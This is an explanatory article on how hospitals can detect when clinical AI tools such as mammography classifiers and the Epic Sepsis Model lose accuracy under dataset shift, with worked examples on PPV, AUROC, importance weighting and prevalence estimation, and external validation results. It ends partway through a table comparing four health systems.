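# Detecting failure of clinical AI tools in new patient populations

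## Clinical AI tools, changing populations and measures of failure

Clinical AI tools are computer programs that analyze medical images or patient records and return a finding, a score or a probability for doctors and nurses to use. Developers build most of them by fitting a machine learning model to data from past patients whose outcomes are known. Hospitals then apply the model to new patients, whose outcomes are not yet known. This works only to the extent that the new patients resemble the past ones. Predictions can become less accurate when a hospital in another region adopts the tool, the local population ages or a laboratory replaces its equipment, and the decline may go unnoticed for months or years.

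ASTP (2025), the health-technology office of the US health department, found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, most often to predict risks for inpatients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled medical devices, mostly for radiology, cardiology or neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). That count excludes some decision-support software because US law does not treat it as a medical device.

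### Two typical tools

Transpara, a commercial mammography product covered in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, is an example of an image classifier. It is a convolutional neural network, a type of model that learns visual patterns from example images. It takes a set of breast X-rays and gives a score from 1 to 10, where 10 is the highest suspicion of cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to screening with this software or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read every examination. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that, in the AI arm, one radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10.

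Risk scores are calculated from hospital records. The Epic Sepsis Model, sold by the records company Epic Systems, estimates which patients will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Its second version combines many small decision trees. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) lists its inputs as age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medications, procedures and earlier use of care. The model computes a score between 0 and 100 for each patient every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses a threshold above which staff receive an alert. At the hospitals in that study, a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Epic reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals were using this version, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated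 Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

### One prediction, from input to outcome

Suppose a woman attends screening under the MASAI arrangement. The software gives her images a score of 4, and one radiologist reads them with the software's marks on screen. If the radiologist sees something suspicious, the clinic recalls her for more tests, and a pathologist examines a tissue sample to determine whether she has cancer. If the radiologist sees nothing, she goes home without a tissue sample being taken, and nobody knows whether the prediction "no cancer" was right until a tumour appears or enough time passes without one. An interval cancer is a cancer that appears after a clear screen, either before the next round or within two years of the last round.

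The sepsis path is faster and involves more people. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied a score called COMPOSER in two emergency departments in San Diego. When a patient's score crossed the threshold, an alert opened on the nurse's screen, and the nurse chose a response, such as "no infection suspected" or a promise to notify the doctor at once. Nurses promised to notify the doctor at once for more than half of the alerts. The doctor then decided whether to order tests and antibiotics.

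Researchers work out afterwards from the record whether a patient had sepsis. Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require a suspected infection (a body-fluid culture plus at least two doses of antibiotics, close together in time) and a rise of two or more points on a scale of organ dysfunction.

In both cases, the label is the confirmed answer (cancer or no cancer, sepsis or no sepsis). Every measure of whether a model works compares its predictions with the labels.

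### Measures of performance

Once a hospital sets a threshold, the model sorts patients into flagged and unflagged. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, which a nurse experiences as how often alerts are right.

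The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not require a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it, with a tie counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it.

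Dutta and colleagues describe AUROC as independent of how common the condition is, which is true as long as the spread of scores stays the same among sick patients and among healthy patients. Their own data show how much AUROC can change when the spread differs. The Epic score reached an AUROC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3 across 198,494 hospital visits, but the same model reached 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. The full set includes about 135,000 emergency visits that ended without admission, and it is presumably much easier to rank a sepsis patient above someone well enough to go home than above someone else who needs to be admitted.

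Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a probability of 0.8, about 80 of them have the condition. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a study of seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years, in which ranking stayed stable while the predicted risks drifted away from the observed ones. If a doctor treats everyone above a 10% risk, such drift can change which patients are treated.

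The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the patient had the condition and 0 if not. A prediction of 0.8 gives a squared difference of 0.04 for a patient with the condition and 0.64 for a patient without it, so lower scores are better. The score reflects both ranking and calibration. It also depends on how common the condition is. Predicting the overall rate for every patient gives a score of 0.16 when 20% have the condition and 0.0475 when 5% do, so a Brier score means little without this baseline.

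### Four kinds of shift

Dataset shift is any difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it now receives. Many authors call it "drift", particularly when the change happens over time. The standard definitions use X for the inputs, Y for the label, P(X) for how often each kind of input occurs, and P(Y|X) for the probability of each label given the inputs.

Under covariate shift, the mix of patients or images, P(X), changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elderly patients that a hospital then uses on younger ones, with the same diagnostic rules. A given set of symptoms and test results still implies the same risk, but the model may have learned that relation poorly for kinds of patients that were rare in its training data.

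Prevalence shift, or label shift, is a change in the share of patients who have a condition, P(Y), while the characteristics of patients with and without the condition, P(X|Y), stay the same. Guan and colleagues describe a sepsis model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis. The model may underestimate every patient's risk if it is moved to a hospital where 20% have sepsis.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given the inputs. Revised diagnostic criteria can cause it overnight. For example, Dutta and colleagues applied three official definitions of sepsis to the same visits, keeping the patients and scores unchanged. Sepsis-3 labelled 2.9% of visits as sepsis and gave an AUROC of 0.89. A definition from US hospital quality reporting labelled 1.2% and gave 0.94, and one from public-health surveillance labelled 2.0% and gave 0.85.

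Acquisition shift is a change in scanners, laboratory tests, protocols or recording practice that alters an AI tool's inputs. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) describe a breast screening case in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, which reports the views of a working group at the UK medicines and devices regulator. A software update to the mammography equipment changed how the images looked, and the AI system, which had not changed, then recalled three times as many women.

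Authors define these categories differently. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, treats acquisition shift as a kind of covariate shift because it changes the appearance of the image. But acquisition shift can also change P(Y|X). If a new laboratory method reads 10% higher on the same blood, a result of 2.0 no longer implies the risk it used to. Rotalinti and colleagues call prevalence shift "target drift" and include in it a change in how hospitals define sepsis. By the definitions above, that change is concept shift, because the same patient receives a different label. They also count a change in the alert threshold as concept drift, though it alters neither the patients nor the disease.

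In practice, these types of shift rarely occur alone. A younger population usually has less disease, so a change to younger patients tends to cause both covariate and prevalence shift. Different causes can also have similar effects. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that a change in image characteristics can alter a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in disease prevalence.

### A worked example: when the condition becomes rarer

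Suppose a hospital applies a model with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 to 1,000 patients. The condition affects 20% of the original population and 5% of the new one, and nothing else differs.

| | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 50 |
| – flagged | 160 | 40 |
| – missed | 40 | 10 |
| Patients without the condition | 800 | 950 |
| – flagged wrongly | 80 | 95 |
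| – left unflagged | 720 | 855 |
| All flagged patients | 240 | 135 |
| PPV | 160 / 240 = 0.67 | 40 / 135 = 0.30 |
| Share of all patients classified correctly | 0.88 | 0.895 |

Sensitivity is 160/200 in the first column and 40/50 in the second, which is 0.80 both times. Specificity is 720/800 and 855/950, again 0.90 both times. PPV still falls by more than half, because there are fewer sick patients to flag and more healthy ones to flag by mistake. In general:

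PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Whether the model got worse depends on the measure. A nurse would say it did, because seven in ten alerts are now false, up from one in three. But the share of patients classified correctly rose slightly, and the number of missed patients fell from 40 to 10.

Suppose the model assigns a risk of 0.67 to each flagged patient and 0.05 to everyone else, which is about right in the first population. Its AUROC is 0.85 in both populations, and its Brier score improves from 0.091 in the first to 0.058 in the second. But in the second population, giving every patient the average risk of 5% would score better still, at 0.0475. In the first, giving every patient the average risk would score 0.16, much worse than the model. The model still ranks patients equally well, but it is now poorly calibrated,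 because it assigns a risk of 0.67 to patients whose actual risk is 0.30. Recalibration would correct the probabilities but would not raise the PPV at this threshold, because the same 135 patients would still be flagged.

### Why labels are late, costly or missing

All of these calculations need labels, which take years to collect in breast screening. MASAI enrolled its last participants in December 2022. In January 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Confirming that a woman did not have cancer can take longer. For one group of Norwegian women whose mammograms had high AI scores but no cancer diagnosis, *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* required two further negative screening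 rounds, with up to six years of follow-up.

Some measures also take longer to obtain than others. Recalled women have further tests soon after screening, so a clinic can calculate PPV early. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of MASAI's first 80,033 participants, in which the AI-supported arm recalled 2.2% of women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000, so a little over a quarter of recalls ended in a cancer diagnosis. A clinic can't calculate sensitivity until the cancers that screening missed are diagnosed, so if it tracks only the measures available early, it will learn about false alarms long before it learns about missed disease.

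The cost of a label comes from the people and procedures needed to produce it. *Breast cancer risk assessment for screening* took cancer diagnoses from pathology reports, found interval cancers by linking records to the screening programme's data, and counted women as cancer-free only if they had been observed for at least two years. Hospitals can compute sepsis labels automatically from electronic records far more cheaply, but someone still has to check that the labels match what happened to the patients. Dutta and colleagues checked theirs by reviewing 35 randomly selected patient records, out of nearly 200,000 visits.

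Some patients never get a label because they move away, or go to another hospital when they get worse. Others get a wrong label by default. Under the Sepsis-3 rules that Wong and colleagues applied, a patient counts as not having had sepsis if no doctor suspected the infection and so none ordered a culture or antibiotics. Treatment can also change the outcome that later serves as the label.

Hospitals therefore use proxy signals, which are measurements that require no labels, to infer whether a model still works. A drift alarm is a statistical test that detects when incoming data or model outputs differ from a reference sample. Label-free performance estimation estimates a model's accuracy from its outputs. Both methods depend on assumptions that unlabelled data alone cannot confirm.

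### Data change, performance loss and patient harm

People who monitor clinical AI tools tend to conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that the data changed, that the model got worse, and that patients were harmed.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, use separate statistical tests for claims about data and claims about performance. For data, the null hypothesis is that patients before and after deployment come from the same distribution. Testing this requires no labels if only the inputs are compared. For performance, the hospital first chooses a measure M, such as accuracy, and a margin τ, the largest drop it will tolerate. It then tests whether M has fallen by more than τ after deployment, which requires post-deployment labels or a substitute for them.

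With enough patients, a statistical test on the data will detect differences far too small to matter to anyone's care. Measured performance can also change while the inputs stay the same. The AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across the three sepsis definitions with identical inputs, so an alarm monitoring inputs would not have detected the change. Outputs can also change for reasons unrelated to patients. In a retrospective comparison of two versions of the mammography software, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers and the older one to 87.1%. A hospital that installed the update and monitored only the scores might well conclude that its patients had changed.

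A claim that a model got worse also needs a stated measure and patient group. In the worked example, PPV and overall accuracy moved in opposite directions. Dolin and colleagues stress that averages can hide differences between patient groups. Suppose sensitivity stays at 0.80 for nine-tenths of the patients with a disease and drops to 0.50 for the remaining tenth. Overall sensitivity is then 0.77, so a hospital with a margin of 0.05 sees no problem, although the model now misses half of the cases in the smaller group.

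Patient harm, meaning injury or a worse health outcome, is another step removed from model performance, because people decide how to act on a prediction before it affects the patient. Dutta and colleagues ran the sepsis score silently, storing the scores in the hospital's system without showing them to clinicians. Errors in that period count against the model's performance, but they could not have influenced anyone's treatment. MASAI, by contrast, measured radiologists working with the software, so its sensitivity of 80.5%, against 73.8% for standard reading, does not isolate the software's performance. If the software alone got worse, an attentive reader might catch its errors or might be misled by them.

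The San Diego study did track nurses' responses, antibiotic timing and deaths. In its statistical model, the expected time from arrival to antibiotics for an 80-year-old man with a given burden of illness was 7.7 hours if the nurse promised to notify the doctor and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. Some of that gap surely reflects how ill the patients looked rather than any effect of the alert. In-hospital mortality among sepsis patients was 9.5% after the launch, compared with the 11.4% that Boussina and colleagues projected from earlier trends. The study compared periods before and after the launch, without randomisation, so it cannot establish that the alerts caused the difference. It also excluded patients who triggered an alert but did not have sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

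## What unlabelled patient data can and cannot show

Before any outcomes arrive, a hospital has two things for each new patient: the inputs X and the model's output f(X). With enough patients, it can estimate P(X), how often each kind of input occurs, very accurately. But the model's error rate depends on more than that:

error on new patients = Σ P_new(x) × P_new(Y ≠ f(x) | x)

The sum runs over every kind of input x. The hospital gets the first factor by counting patients. The second factor is the chance that the model is wrong about a patient with that input. It depends on P(Y|X), the probability of disease given the inputs, which nobody can calculate from records without diagnoses. Suppose 100 new patients have the same X-ray findings and the model classifies them all as healthy. If 2 of them have the disease, the model makes 2 errors, and if 60 do, it makes 60, but the unlabelled records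 are identical in both cases.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even someone with perfect knowledge of the old data, including labels, and of the new patients' inputs could work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new patients only if some assumption about the shift left exactly one possible P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the inputs, for those patients.

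Suppose two versions of P(Y|X) both fit everything the hospital knows, but differ for some inputs. Consider a classifier that predicts "healthy" wherever the first version gives the higher risk and "sick" wherever the second does. On the inputs where the versions differ, this classifier is wrong more often under the first version than under the second. Its overall error rate therefore depends on which version is true, and the hospital can't tell. For a particular classifier, the two error rates might coincide, because extra mistakes in one group can offset fewer mistakes in another, but the hospital would need some reason to expect this.

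Every label-free method therefore relies on an assumption about P(Y|X), whether or not its developers state it, including methods based on a model's confidence or on disagreement between models. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, guarantee that their disagreement monitor works, but only under certain assumptions about the shift and the labels. Covariate shift and prevalence shift are the two simplest assumptions, and each leads to a formula that a hospital can apply.

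### Reweighting old patients when the mix changes

Under covariate shift, P(Y|X) is the same for old and new patients, so the model's chance of error for a given input, e(x), is also the same. This allows a rearrangement:

error on new patients = Σ P_new(x) × e(x) = Σ P_old(x) × [P_new(x) / P_old(x)] × e(x)

The second form multiplies and divides by P_old(x), which leaves the total unchanged but makes it an average over old patients, whose labels the hospital has. Each old patient counts in proportion to the ratio in brackets, called the importance weight. If a type of patient is twice as common at the new hospital, each old patient of that type counts double.

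Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of younger patients and 15% of older ones. The old data contain 800 younger and 200 older patients, while 30% of the new hospital's patients are younger and 70% are older.

| | Younger | Older | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old patients | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Errors among them | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Importance weight | 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 | 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5 | |
| Weighted errors | 15 | 105 | 120 |

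The error rate was 7% in the old population, and the estimate for the new one is 12%. The hospital can calculate this estimate before it has any labels for the new patients.

Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) used these weights to fit models. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) applied them to validation. It proved that the weighted error estimate is almost unbiased under covariate shift for any type of model and any measure of error, provided that the weights are known and finite. The paper also used validation to choose between versions of a model in a simulation with one input variable and 150 training examples. Ordinary validation led to an average test error of 0.356, while weighted validation led to 0.077, close to the 0.069 achieved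 by using the test labels to choose.

An unbiased estimate is right on average, but any single estimate can differ noticeably from the true value. In the example above, 30 errors among 200 older patients account for 105 of the 120 weighted errors. The new estimate has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the original 7%, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 8.5% to 15.5%.

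The weights are also much harder to estimate for images than for two age groups, because a hospital can't count how often each possible mammogram occurs. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* notes that estimating the old and new distributions separately and then dividing one by the other tends to work poorly. A hospital could instead weight by a few variables, such as age and type of scanner, but it would have to assume that the error rate within each group is the same in both populations. This is a stronger assumption than covariate shift in the full inputs. If most of the new hospital's older patients are over 85 and the model misclassifies 25% of the older group, the true error rate is 0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 25% = 19%, but the age-weighted estimate would still be 12%.

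Dolin and colleagues describe the assumption that P(Y|X) is unchanged as "typically unverifiable in practice". *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows how badly reweighting can go wrong if the assumption is false. In one version of its example, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. In the old data, the label is 0 for inputs between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 for all others. All the new inputs are above 0.9. The classifier answers 1 below a single cut-off and 0 above it.

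Fitting this classifier to the old data puts the cut-off at 0.7, because misclassifying the top tenth adds less error than misclassifying the stretch from 0.7 to 0.9. Reweighting the old data to match the new inputs moves the cut-off to the top, so the classifier answers 1 for everyone. If the new labels are 1, as they were for similar inputs in the old data, reweighting reduces the error from 100% to zero. If the new labels are 0, it increases the error from zero to 100%. The old data and the new inputs are the same in both cases, so they cannot show whether reweighting will help.

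Their result is about training a classifier, but the same problem affects error estimates. The weighted estimate for the original classifier, with its cut-off at 0.7, is 100% in both cases but correct in only one.

### Patients with no counterpart in the old data

Importance weighting also requires every kind of patient at the new hospital to occur in the old data, a condition called overlap. P_old(x) must be above zero wherever P_new(x) is. If 10% of the new patients are children and the old data contain none, the weight for children would be 0.10 divided by zero, and there would be no children's records to apply it to.

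The hospital can then only calculate a range. Suppose the new mix is 30% younger adults, 60% older adults and 10% children. The adults contribute 0.30 × 5% + 0.60 × 15% = 10.5 percentage points to the error rate. The children contribute between 0 and 10 points, so the total is between 10.5% and 20.5%. Software that averages over the original patients and rescales their weights to add up to one would return 11.7%, without indicating that it had left out the children.

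If the old data contain a few children, their weights are large but finite, which Sugiyama and colleagues call "weak" extrapolation. The estimate is then valid on average, but it depends on how the model happened to perform on those few patients.

Overlap is harder to define for images, since hardly any two are identical. Ben-David and colleagues illustrate the problem with old inputs that are all odd multiples of a very small number and new inputs that are all even multiples of it. The two sets cover the same range, and a test that compares how many points fall in any given interval would find almost no difference. But the sets share no points, so the new points could have any labels without violating the covariate shift assumption. In the example, every old label is 0 and every new label is 1, and a classifier that makes no errors on the old data is wrong about nearly all the new points.

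Ruling out such cases requires a further assumption, for example that similar images carry similar risks. This is often reasonable, but a small lesion may barely change an image and still greatly change the patient's risk. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* similarly concludes that, without strong prior knowledge of the task, guaranteeing the performance of models trained under covariate shift would require prohibitively large training samples.

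### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) begins with a hypothetical clinic that trains a pneumonia model on chest X-rays in August. In the training data 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and for several months the model flags about 0.1% of new patients. In January it flags 5%. The clinic wants to know whether the model is still accurate and how common pneumonia now is.

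Covariate shift is a poor assumption here because it requires P(Y|X) to stay the same. In the paper's example, a cough is more likely to mean pneumonia during an epidemic, so P(Y|X) changes. But pneumonia may well look the same on an X-ray in January as in August. This is prevalence shift, where P(X|Y) stays the same.

The model's answer depends only on the image, so if sick patients' images look the same as before, the model flags the same share of them. The same goes for healthy patients. Sensitivity and specificity therefore carry over to the new population. If p is the prevalence and q is the flag rate, meaning the share of all patients whom the model flags, then:

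q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first term is the sick patients whom the model flags and the second is the healthy patients whom it flags by mistake. Solving for p gives:

p = (q − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The earlier model, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, flagged 24% of patients when the prevalence was 20%. If it flags 13.5% of new patients, the prevalence is (0.135 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.05. The hospital can then work out the numbers of missed patients and false alarms, as in the earlier example.

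Epidemiologists knew this correction long before it appeared in machine learning. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence and explained how to correct it. Lipton and colleagues, who learned of the epidemiological work after submitting their paper, added proofs of error bounds and applied the method to complex inputs such as images, for any number of classes.

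Their version, black-box shift estimation, uses only the model's outputs and works even if the model is biased or badly calibrated. Besides prevalence shift, it requires that the old data contain every condition that occurs among the new patients, and that the model's outputs differ enough between conditions to separate them. With a single disease, this second requirement means that sensitivity and specificity must not add up to exactly 1. For example, a model that flags 30% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones will flag 30% of patients whatever the prevalence.

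The estimate can be quite imprecise. With 1,000 new patients, random variation in the flag rate alone gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 8% around the estimated prevalence of 5%. Small errors in the old figures also matter. If the specificity is really 0.88, the same flag rate implies a prevalence of only 2.2%.

An impossible prevalence estimate shows that an assumption must be wrong. For example, a flag rate of 8% would imply a prevalence of −2.9%. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator, describes estimates below zero or above one as inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. But for this model every flag rate between 10% and 80% gives a possible prevalence, so the check detects a wrong assumption only when the flag rate falls outside that range.

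*Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that use a model's confidence to estimate its performance without labels. On chest X-rays, all of them struggled when disease prevalence changed.

### The same flag rate in two different worlds

If a hospital's flag rate falls from 24% to 13.5%, the condition could have become rarer, as the formula would suggest, or the tool could have become less sensitive. The flag rate would also be 13.5% if the prevalence had stayed at 20% and the sensitivity had fallen to 0.275, because 0.275 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.135.

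| Per 1,000 patients | The condition became rarer | The model misses more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 5% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.275 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All flagged patients | 135 | 135 |
| – with the condition | 40 | 55 |
| – without it | 95 | 80 |
| All unflagged patients | 865 | 865 |
| – with the condition (missed) | 10 | 145 |
| – without it | 855 | 720 |
| PPV | 0.30 | 0.41 |

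The model misses 10 patients per 1,000 in the first scenario and 145 in the second. Its alerts are right more often in the second, so nurses who judged it by its alerts would think better of it there, even though it misses nearly three-quarters of the patients who have the disease. If the specificity is still 0.90, a flag rate of 13.5% is compatible with any prevalence p from about 4% upwards, and the model misses 900p − 35 patients per 1,000.

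For some causes, the hospital could tell these scenarios apart by looking at the images as well as the flag rate. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the old labelled patients to match the estimated prevalence, then testing whether their inputs match those of the new patients. If a new scanner had blurred every image, the inputs would not match, and the hospital would know that a change in prevalence was not the whole explanation.

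But suppose that 150 of the 200 sick patients in the second world have a form of the disease that doesn't show in their images, so they look exactly like healthy patients. The other 50 look as sick patients always did. The model flags 40 of the 50, the same proportion as before, and 15 of the 150, because it flags 10% of patients who look healthy. In total, it flags 55 of the sick patients and misses 145, as in the table. The hospital's data now consist of 50 patients who look sick and 950 who look healthy, exactly as they would if the prevalence had fallen to 5%. The images and the model's scores therefore have the same distribution in both worlds.

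A third explanation is covariate shift. If, for simplicity, the flag is the only input, then under covariate shift a flagged patient still has a 160/240 chance of having the condition and an unflagged patient a 40/760 chance. At a flag rate of 13.5%, the model misses about 46 patients per 1,000 and raises 45 false alarms, an error rate of 9.1%. Under prevalence shift, the error rate is 10.5%. Garg and colleagues prove a similar result for inputs that follow two overlapping bell curves, one for each class. When the proportions of the two curves change, the covariate shift and prevalence shift formulas give different error rates for any classifier, so no method can be right under both assumptions.

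Medical knowledge can make one assumption more plausible than another. Lipton and colleagues argue that assuming prevalence shift suits diagnosis, because diseases cause symptoms, whereas assuming covariate shift suits predicting effects from causes. Many risk scores use both causes and effects of a disease as inputs. A sepsis score may include age, which affects the risk of sepsis, and blood pressure, which sepsis lowers. If an unobserved factor influences both the inputs and the disease, neither assumption holds exactly, although Lipton and colleagues note that prevalence shift may still be a good approximation.

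### Information that could separate them

Diagnoses for a small random sample of unflagged patients would probably be enough to tell the two worlds apart. About 1.2% of unflagged patients have the condition in the first world and 16.8% in the second, so a sample of 100 should contain about 1 case in the first and about 17 in the second. A sample of 100 flagged patients would contain about 30 cases in the first world and about 41 in the second. That difference is much less clear, and it is easy to misread because the higher number comes from the world where the model has got worse. Unfortunately, flagged patients usually get further tests first.

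An independent estimate of prevalence would also help, either from a disease registry that covers the same patients or from a laboratory test whose accuracy has not changed. If 200 out of 1,000 patients have the condition and the model flags only 135 people, it must miss at least 65. If only 50 have the condition, it can't miss more than 50. These limits hold whatever the sensitivity and specificity are. Equipment logs are weaker evidence. If the hospital replaced a scanner in the week the flag rate fell, a loss of sensitivity becomes more likely, but the log doesn't show how large the loss is.

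Under concept shift, all of these checks except the diagnoses can miss the failure. In the original population, the prevalence was 20% and the flag rate was 24%. If the relation between inputs and disease broke down completely, flagged patients would be no more likely to be sick than anyone else. Among 1,000 patients, 48 of the 240 flagged would have the condition, as would 152 of the 760 unflagged. Sensitivity would drop from 0.80 to 0.24. The inputs, scores, flag rate and prevalence would be unchanged, and the equipment log might have no entry.

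Adding another measurement or a second model does not solve this in general. Either one is just another input, and the relation between the larger set of inputs and the disease can still change while the inputs stay the same. Detecting such a change requires confirmed outcomes for individual patients, matched to the model's predictions for them. These outcomes describe only the period they come from, so a hospital that uses last month's outcomes to judge this month's predictions assumes that P(Y|X) has not changed since.

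## Observed performance in new hospitals and changed populations

Once outcomes are known, researchers can measure how well a tool performed in a new patient population. The results vary widely, and much of the variation comes from how each study defined the disease, chose its patients and counted predictions. The Epic Sepsis Model is the best example because many hospitals have used it and published their results.

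### The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and turns the total into a score, and every hospital used the same weights. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic's own documentation gave an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 across three sites. An early outside test in a group of five hospitals, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019), found the model moderately accurate and better than the early-warning score the hospitals already had.

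*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of only 0.63 for the model at the University of Michigan's academic health system. The study covers 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and counts a score of 6 or higher as an alert.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
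| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 patients in total, so its PPV was 12%, and staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Only 183 of the 843 had not received timely antibiotics.

Epic and the Michigan researchers measured different things, so the drop from around 0.80 to 0.63 can't be attributed solely to moving the model to a new hospital. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, explained the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic developed the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could be credited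 with predicting sepsis that a doctor had just recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that its definition of sepsis was not the clinically meaningful one.

Two other evaluations of version 1, both cited by Dutta and colleagues, give an idea of how much these choices matter. Cull and colleagues defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. Kamran and colleagues, at Michigan, found an AUROC of 0.62, which fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they counted only the scores from before treatment began. With the same hospital and model, the stricter timing rule alone lowered the AUROC by 0.15, about as much as the whole gap between Epic's figures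 and the 2021 result.

Patel and colleagues pooled three studies of version 1, covering 11 sites and 922,754 hospital encounters, and found an AUROC of 0.65 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.70). AUROCs at individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. This range is more informative than the heterogeneity index, I², which was 99.7%. I² is the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences between sites rather than chance. With tens of thousands of patients at each site, chance variation is so small that I² would exceed 90% even if the sites typically differed from their mean AUROC by only 0.02.

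Nine of the 11 sites were hospitals in a single network, which Lyons and colleagues evaluated together. Comparing these hospitals is better than comparing Epic's figures with Michigan's, since one team presumably applied the same definition of sepsis throughout. The model performed worst at the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56, which are nearly useless. It performed best at two hospitals where 4% to 5% had sepsis, with a mediocre AUROC of 0.72. The hospitals with more sepsis probably also had sicker and more complicated patients, and may have recorded their data differently, so the AUROCs alone can't show why performance varied.

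### Version 2 at four health systems

Hospitals can fine-tune Epic's second version, released in 2022, by refitting the model's parameters to their own past records. In 2026, Wong, Currey and colleagues published a prospective study of 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned the model before switching it on. Michigan and Oregon each contributed one large academic hospital that takes complex referrals. Emory contributed six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth a safety-net hospital, which treats many patients who could not otherwise afford care.

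| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate among patients analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Median number of scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
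| PPV at that score | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

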